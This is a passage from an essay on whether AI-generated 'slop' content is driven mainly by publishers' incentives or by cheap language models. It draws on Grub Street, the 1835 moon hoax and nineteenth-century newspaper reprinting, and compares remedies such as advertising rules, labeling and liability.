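Recent theoretical work makes other assumptions. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* models an AI system that depends on human work, with creators deciding how much of their work to share with it. Sharing more makes the AI a stronger competitor, so the platform may have to offer creators part of the revenue from AI content. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) models a platform that needs a certain amount of content on each subject and can get some of it from AI at little extra cost. The platform asks human creators what their work would cost before deciding how much to buy from them.

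*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models creators who choose between making something by hand, using AI and making nothing. Handmade work matches the creator's tastes but takes effort, while AI content follows a fixed pattern that the creator doesn't control. If that pattern favors common tastes, people with unusual ones will find less to read as more creators switch to AI.

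Readers can change their behavior too. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) examines how content quality and readers' choosiness affect each other, and when good work can survive. Publishers have a reason to pay for quality when readers are choosy. If readers stop trying to tell good pages from bad, a careful publisher has higher costs than a careless one but gets no more visitors.

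*Dream machine* optimistically expects audiences to give their attention to work that deserves it. That seems more plausible for a musician with fans than for a web page, since readers have to click on a page before they can judge its quality.

The evidence from real markets is indirect. Graphite's figures suggest that Google's search results gave human writers some protection in 2025, but Brown Brothers Media's articles crowded out real journalism in Google News a year later. Neither finding shows how much income human publishers lost to slop, and many were also losing visitors to Google's AI Overviews.

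Some publishers can avoid much of the competition with automated blogs. 404 Media publishes two to six articles a day and gets most of its income from paying subscribers, who have already decided they like its work. It says it isn't really competing with those blogs, because advertising alone wouldn't support its staff.

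## Are incentives or AI tools to blame for slop?

404 Media's reliance on subscribers suggests that a publisher's source of income matters a lot, whatever tools its competitors use. Some writers go further and argue that slop has little to do with AI.

### The continuity argument

The web designer Jim Nielsen writes in *In The Beginning There Was Slop* that "slop isn't made by AI. It's made by humans". He thinks a lot of early blogging was slop because the writers put no thought or care into it, not because of blogging software such as WordPress. In February 2026 the education writer Stephen Downes agreed and gave other examples, including pamphlets, pulp novels, B-movies and many of the amateur websites on Geocities.

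Neither of them discusses money. Alex Wright, in *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think*, does. He argues that nineteenth-century editors recycled cheap material as "a rational response to a market", and that AI slop is the predictable result of similar rewards. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. People produced errors, copies, fake bylines and empty articles long before language models.
2. They did so mainly because publishers earned money from volume and attention, whether or not the work was good.
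3. Publishers still earn money in this way.
4. AI slop is therefore mainly an incentive problem, and remedies should aim at payment and distribution.

The history of blog networks and content farms strongly supports the first premise. The third is hard to dispute while advertisers still pay for space on AI content farms. The second is less certain, because in the Kenyan trial, paying freelancers by pageviews changed what they wrote about, but editors rated the accuracy and depth of their articles about the same.

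These premises also aren't enough to support the conclusion. If incentives have stayed the same since 2010, they can explain why people make slop, but not why there is more of it now.

### Grub Street and the moon hoax

The continuity argument is easier to test over a longer period. In early eighteenth-century London, Grub Street was a street with cheap lodgings, and its name came to stand for the trade of writing pamphlets, satires and sensational stories for money. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary records "grubstreet" as a word for any "mean production".

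Grub Street's income came mostly from selling copies and partly from politicians. Between 1731 and 1741, Robert Walpole's government reportedly spent about £50,000 bribing newspapers. Hack work therefore doesn't depend on advertising, though it seems to need somebody to pay for quantity or loyalty.

The New York Sun, which Benjamin Day founded in 1833, is closer to a modern website. It sold for one cent when most of the city's papers cost six, so it needed a large audience to make a profit (Untapped Cities, 2024). On August 25, 1835, it began a six-part series claiming that the astronomer John Herschel had seen life on the moon, including bat-winged people. The Sun credited the series to a Scottish journal that had stopped publishing two years earlier, and the supposed narrator, Herschel's companion Andrew Grant, did not exist.

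Other papers began reprinting the series before it had finished, according to the Library of Congress' *Belief, Legend, and the Great Moon Hoax* (2014). The New York Evening Post ran it on the front page and called it "very important, if true" on page two, according to Readex's *Very important, if true* (2017). The phrase "if true" is much like the "reportedly" of 2014. Several papers called the story a hoax within days, but their denials took weeks to begin catching up with it, and the Sun never retracted it. In 1837 Herschel was still complaining that people "pestered" him about it in four languages, according to the Clements Library's *The Quarto*.

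Money was at least part of the motive. According to Black's *In Defense of Vespertilio-homo* (2019), the Sun's circulation had almost doubled by the end of the series, though popular accounts have exaggerated the gain. The probable author, the Sun journalist Richard Adams Locke, may have meant it as satire. One of his likely targets was a minister who had calculated that the solar system had more than 21 trillion inhabitants. Wright believes that Day planned the story as a prank on rival editors. Black thinks we can only guess whether Day knew from the start that the story was a joke, but argues that he sold it as a hoax to make money.

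The moon hoax is a good precedent for invented sources and unchecked reprinting, but not for slop, because its author put a lot of work into it. The Albany Argus recognized it as satire and still thought it well worth the space.

### Filling the page with scissors

Ordinary reprinting resembles slop more closely, since the aim was often just to fill a page. According to the Viral Texts project at Northeastern University, nineteenth-century American editors sent one another copies of their papers for free use, and the law did not usually protect newspaper texts as intellectual property. On larger papers, an "exchanges editor" clipped items from the papers that arrived and filed them by length. If a page had a four-inch gap, the editor could take an item from the four-inch drawer, the literary scholar Ryan Cordell told Vice. In 1856, a new editor in Louisiana promised readers that scissors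 would be his "principal assistant", because "a good selection is always preferable to a bad editorial".

In *Reprinting, Circulation, and the Network Author in Antebellum Newspapers*, Cordell (2015) used software to search a large digital archive for repeated passages and found about 40,000 texts that newspapers had reprinted before 1861. Most appeared two or three times, but some ran in 20 or more papers from New England to Hawaii. The project has since identified over 100,000 groups of matching texts, according to *Viral Images* (2026). Editors credited their sources unevenly, as French news sites did in 2013.

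Much of the material was useful, however. The second most reprinted text was a recipe for laundry starch. "Maxims to Guide a Young Man", a list of advice such as "Make few promises", appeared in at least 35 papers. Readers cut out such items and kept them in scrapbooks. Some editors also had reasons to reprint besides saving money. RRCHNM's *What the Editors Reprinted*, a study of 65 issues of Black newspapers, found that the papers reprinted, quoted or mentioned 287 other periodicals, and argues that their editors did so partly to establish their authority as journalists.

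These newspaper editors had the same reason to copy as the owners of spam blogs, but they produced something that readers valued. One explanation is that a newspaper had only a few pages, so editors had to choose, because printing a dull item meant leaving out a better one. A website has room for every item, and its owner can let Google choose among them.

In *Towards a Bibliography for AI Systems*, Cordell writes that reprinting and language models' reuse of text are "not identical" but share "a family resemblance". In a small test, he asked GPT-4 for a biography of the nineteenth-century columnist Fanny Fern. The result shared 57 four-word sequences with her Wikipedia page, between 21 and 27 with each of three other online biographies, and none with a fifth. An exchanges editor who clipped an item knew which paper it came from, while the user of a language model usually can't tell where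 a phrase originated.

Wright expects AI slop to decline because cheap recycled news did. He writes that the Sun "eventually drowned" among its imitators, which made room for better newspapers. But the Sun survived until 1950 and gained a reputation as a serious paper. Its history suggests that a sensational publisher can improve, though it gives little reason to expect quick improvement.

### A separate history of writing machines

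Grub Street and the penny press are precedents for the business of slop. The historian Jill Lepore traced the history of its technology in a May 2026 essay, "The Prehistory of A.I. Slop", which covers more than 70 years, according to the article-recommendation site Longreads. In 1961 Life magazine warned in a headline that computers might soon "outthink" man. Three years later, a book of free verse published in Montreal listed "an electronic computer" as its author. One of its sentences reads, in translation, "The apple shapes the world, but the rain enhances the grapes."

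*They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, a 2025 essay in The New York Review of Books, starts its account in 1950 with Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories. Shannon suspected that everyone unconsciously knows the statistics of their own language, such as which words tend to occur together, and he tested this on his wife, Betty.

Shannon generated text to study language, and the Montreal book was an experiment; neither was meant to sell advertising. For decades, machine writing produced little slop because hardly anyone could mistake its output for ordinary prose. As late as 2017, a neural network trained on recipes by the researcher Janelle Shane generated "Artichoke Gelatin Dogs". Commercial demand for cheap text had already existed for centuries, and people had met it by hand or with crude software such as article spinners. AI slop became common only once machines could write fluently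 at very low cost.

### The same motive at a lower cost

Critics of the continuity argument can accept that motives haven't changed and still blame the tools. Suppose a publisher ranks every possible topic by how much a page about it would earn, and the earnings fall steadily down the list:

earnings from the page ranked n = $15,000 ÷ n

If an article costs $15, the 1,000 highest-earning topics at least break even, but if it costs 1.4 cents, the cost of a rewrite with GPT-6.2 Sol, about 1.07 million do. The publisher is no greedier and advertisers pay the same rates, yet over a thousand times as many pages are worth publishing. The numbers are invented, and the real increase depends on how quickly earnings fall from one topic to the next.

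In Tom's Guide's *Clickbait evolved into AI slop*, the marketing professor Deidre Popovich compares making slop to playing the lottery, because creators can keep posting variations until one succeeds. A Gawker writer also compared frequent posting to playing the lottery, but that writer's posts each took time to write. Popovich also thinks slop is harder to recognize than clickbait, because it can look like a normal, helpful post.

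The same calculation also partly supports the view that incentives are to blame. Even at the lower cost, if advertising rates halved, the number of pages worth publishing would halve too. But rates would have to fall by 99.9% to bring the number back to 1,000.

The fall in the cost of producing content may have caused most of the increase in slop, but nobody is likely to reverse it, since cheap models are widely available and getting cheaper. Particular companies, however, decide how to pay for and rank content, and they could change those decisions. A person could therefore blame AI for the increase and still agree with Wright about where to look for a remedy.

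YouTube's decision in December 2026 to stop paying for AI-generated music should provide some evidence. If uploads of such music fall sharply, payment was probably the main reason for them. If they barely fall, the result will be harder to interpret, because the uploaders may earn money from their tracks on other services.

### Slop that no advertiser pays for

Advertising can't explain slop made by people who earn nothing from pageviews. Kommers and colleagues describe employees who use AI to produce an endless stream of reports they don't believe matter, and note that others call such material "workslop". They also mention scientists who could use AI to publish one minor advance after another, and dictators who could use it for propaganda. Students who have a chatbot write their essays are a similar case.

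Supporters of the continuity argument can reply that these people have incentives too. An employee wants to look busy, a student wants a grade, and both may expect that nobody will read the work closely. People padded reports and essays for the same reasons before 2022. Under this broader version of the argument, slop appears wherever people are rewarded for producing text that nobody checks.

The broader version is more plausible, but almost everything people do has some motive, so "incentives cause slop" could become true of any case and explain very little. It also makes the proposed remedies less useful. Changing advertising rates would do nothing about a 40-page report that a manager requested and will never read. Fixing that would require the manager to read such reports or no longer request them.

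### Good work under the same incentives

Publishers with the same business model often did work of different quality, so pay didn't determine quality. Gawker published scoops as well as junk under its traffic bonuses, and Quartz checked the condom rumor that other sites passed on. The Sun is an even better example because, while selling for a penny, it printed the moon hoax and was also a pioneer in hiring reporters to go out and find news.

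The continuity argument requires only that bad incentives make bad work more likely. That is reasonable, but editors, professional standards and personal pride may also affect quality, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Nielsen's explanation is a lack of care, which isn't the same as a bad incentive. A well-paid writer can be careless, and some of Demand Media's writers may have taken care over a $15 article.

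### Is slop worth having?

Kommers and colleagues question the assumption, shared by both sides of this dispute, that slop is a problem. "People want more content than humans can supply," they write, because many tastes are too unusual for anyone to serve at a profit. Economists call the balance between the benefits of variety and the cost of producing it "optimum product diversity". When production becomes almost free, this balance shifts, and a story that only ten people want can be worth making. Kommers and colleagues give examples such as a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger and a realistic picture of oneself walking on the moon.

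Much of this isn't slop by Simon Willison's definition, because the person who receives it asked for it. The argument is therefore a better defense of AI-generated content in general than of pages that content farms push at strangers. Kommers and colleagues also ask why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value. For web pages, part of the answer is that publishers get paid even when readers are disappointed.

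Kommers and colleagues also argue that slop has aesthetic value. In a 1939 essay, the art critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch, his term for formulaic commercial culture, and singled out the popular songs of Tin Pan Alley and the paintings of Norman Rockwell. Many of those songs are now part of the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has his own museum. Kommers and colleagues suspect that today's critics may be repeating Greenberg's mistake, and that people can use even crude AI pictures to express something that matters to them.

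Deni Ellis Béchard makes a related argument from history in Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*. After printing was invented, sellers hawked chapbooks and ballads for pennies, and some of these inspired Shakespeare and Coleridge. Jonathan Swift and Daniel Defoe wrote for the Grub Street market. By 1908 about 8,000 nickelodeons, or five-cent cinemas, were showing films nonstop. Many of the films were rubbish, but the nickelodeons helped build the industry that later made better ones. Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese learned their trade on B-movies in the 1960s and 1970s.

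Examples like these suffer from survivorship bias. People remember Swift and have forgotten most of the writers who worked alongside him, so a list of famous names can't show what share of cheap work was good. It also leaves out any good work that failed because cheap work took its readers. Béchard concedes that much mass-produced culture has been forgettable, and that slop now costs its makers almost nothing while readers have to question what they see.

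Cordell's data reduce this problem, because he looked for the texts newspapers reprinted most, not for authors who later became famous. He found mainly short, practical texts by people who are now forgotten. His data still include only successes, since they leave out items that no other editor reprinted.

Low-budget media also helped later art in a way AI slop may not. B-movie studios had to hire directors, who learned by making bad films. Someone who generates 5,000 articles a month without reading them gets little practice at writing. People who spend hours refining AI videos may well learn something, and Béchard is right that some AI work has been original. But Willison's definition of slop doesn't cover their work.

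Shaun Davies (2025), in *Dismiss AI slop at your peril*, relies on a different historical pattern, the panics that greeted writing, printing, photography and television. Davies runs an AI training company, so he has an interest in the technology's reputation. He concedes that some critics were partly right. Twenty-four-hour television news, for example, did favor speed over careful checking. He advises publishers to experiment with AI instead of dismissing it, because it will improve. AI probably will improve, but that won't make content farms check their articles.

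Davies still advises against starting a "slop farm", which he expects to collapse under unlimited competition for limited attention and advertising money. Individual farms may well fail for that reason, but the total amount of slop could stay high because a new operator can replace a failed one for a few hundred dollars.

### Which remedies each view favors

Each diagnosis points to different remedies, though some remedies suit more than one:

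| Remedy | Who has most reason to favor it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold advertising from unreviewed pages | People who blame incentives | Doesn't affect offices, schools or propaganda |
| Rank posts by quality instead of predicted engagement | People who blame incentives | Platforms lose some engagement |
| Have readers pay directly | People who blame incentives | One-time visitors rarely subscribe |
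| Label AI-generated content | People who blame the tools, and those who enjoy the content | Misses human slop and unlabeled AI content |
| Make publishers liable for false claims | Both sides | Many operators are hard to find |

The first two remedies depend on advertisers and platforms, and past penalties have had mixed results. Tom's Guide doubts that social media companies will act firmly until slop threatens their income. It notes that Meta could earn more than $50 billion in 2026 from Reels, its short videos, and that Facebook had just urged the article's writer to create posts with a Meta-owned AI tool.

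Labels would let people who like AI content find it and everyone else avoid it. According to the continuity argument, they address the wrong problem because they show how a page was made, not whether anyone took care over it. Labeling also depends on honest publishers or good detectors. Angie Waller of Graphika, a company that studies social media, told Tom's Guide that reliably detecting AI images at scale is still difficult.

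Liability restores a cost to each page, an advantage that the debate tends to overlook. Suppose one unchecked article in 10,000 leads to a successful claim for $10,000. The expected cost is then $1 an article, about 70 times the cost of generating it with Sol, and a publisher could reduce it by checking its articles. The same rule would apply to human content farms. But the law usually requires somebody who has suffered harm and can sue. Herschel might have had a complaint against the Sun, but the NASA engineer in Space Daily was invented and so can't sue.

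A direct charge on publication is another way to raise the cost. In 1712, Britain's Parliament taxed half-sheet newspapers a halfpenny a copy, partly to silence the government's critics. Swift, who said he had published at least seven penny papers in the previous fortnight, wrote that Grub Street was "dead and gone". Several newspapers closed. Other publishers found that a six-page paper counted as a pamphlet, which was taxed at two shillings a sheet for the whole edition, however many copies it sold. On 3,000 copies, that cut the tax from 125 shillings to about three. These publishers expanded their papers to six pages and padded out the extra space.
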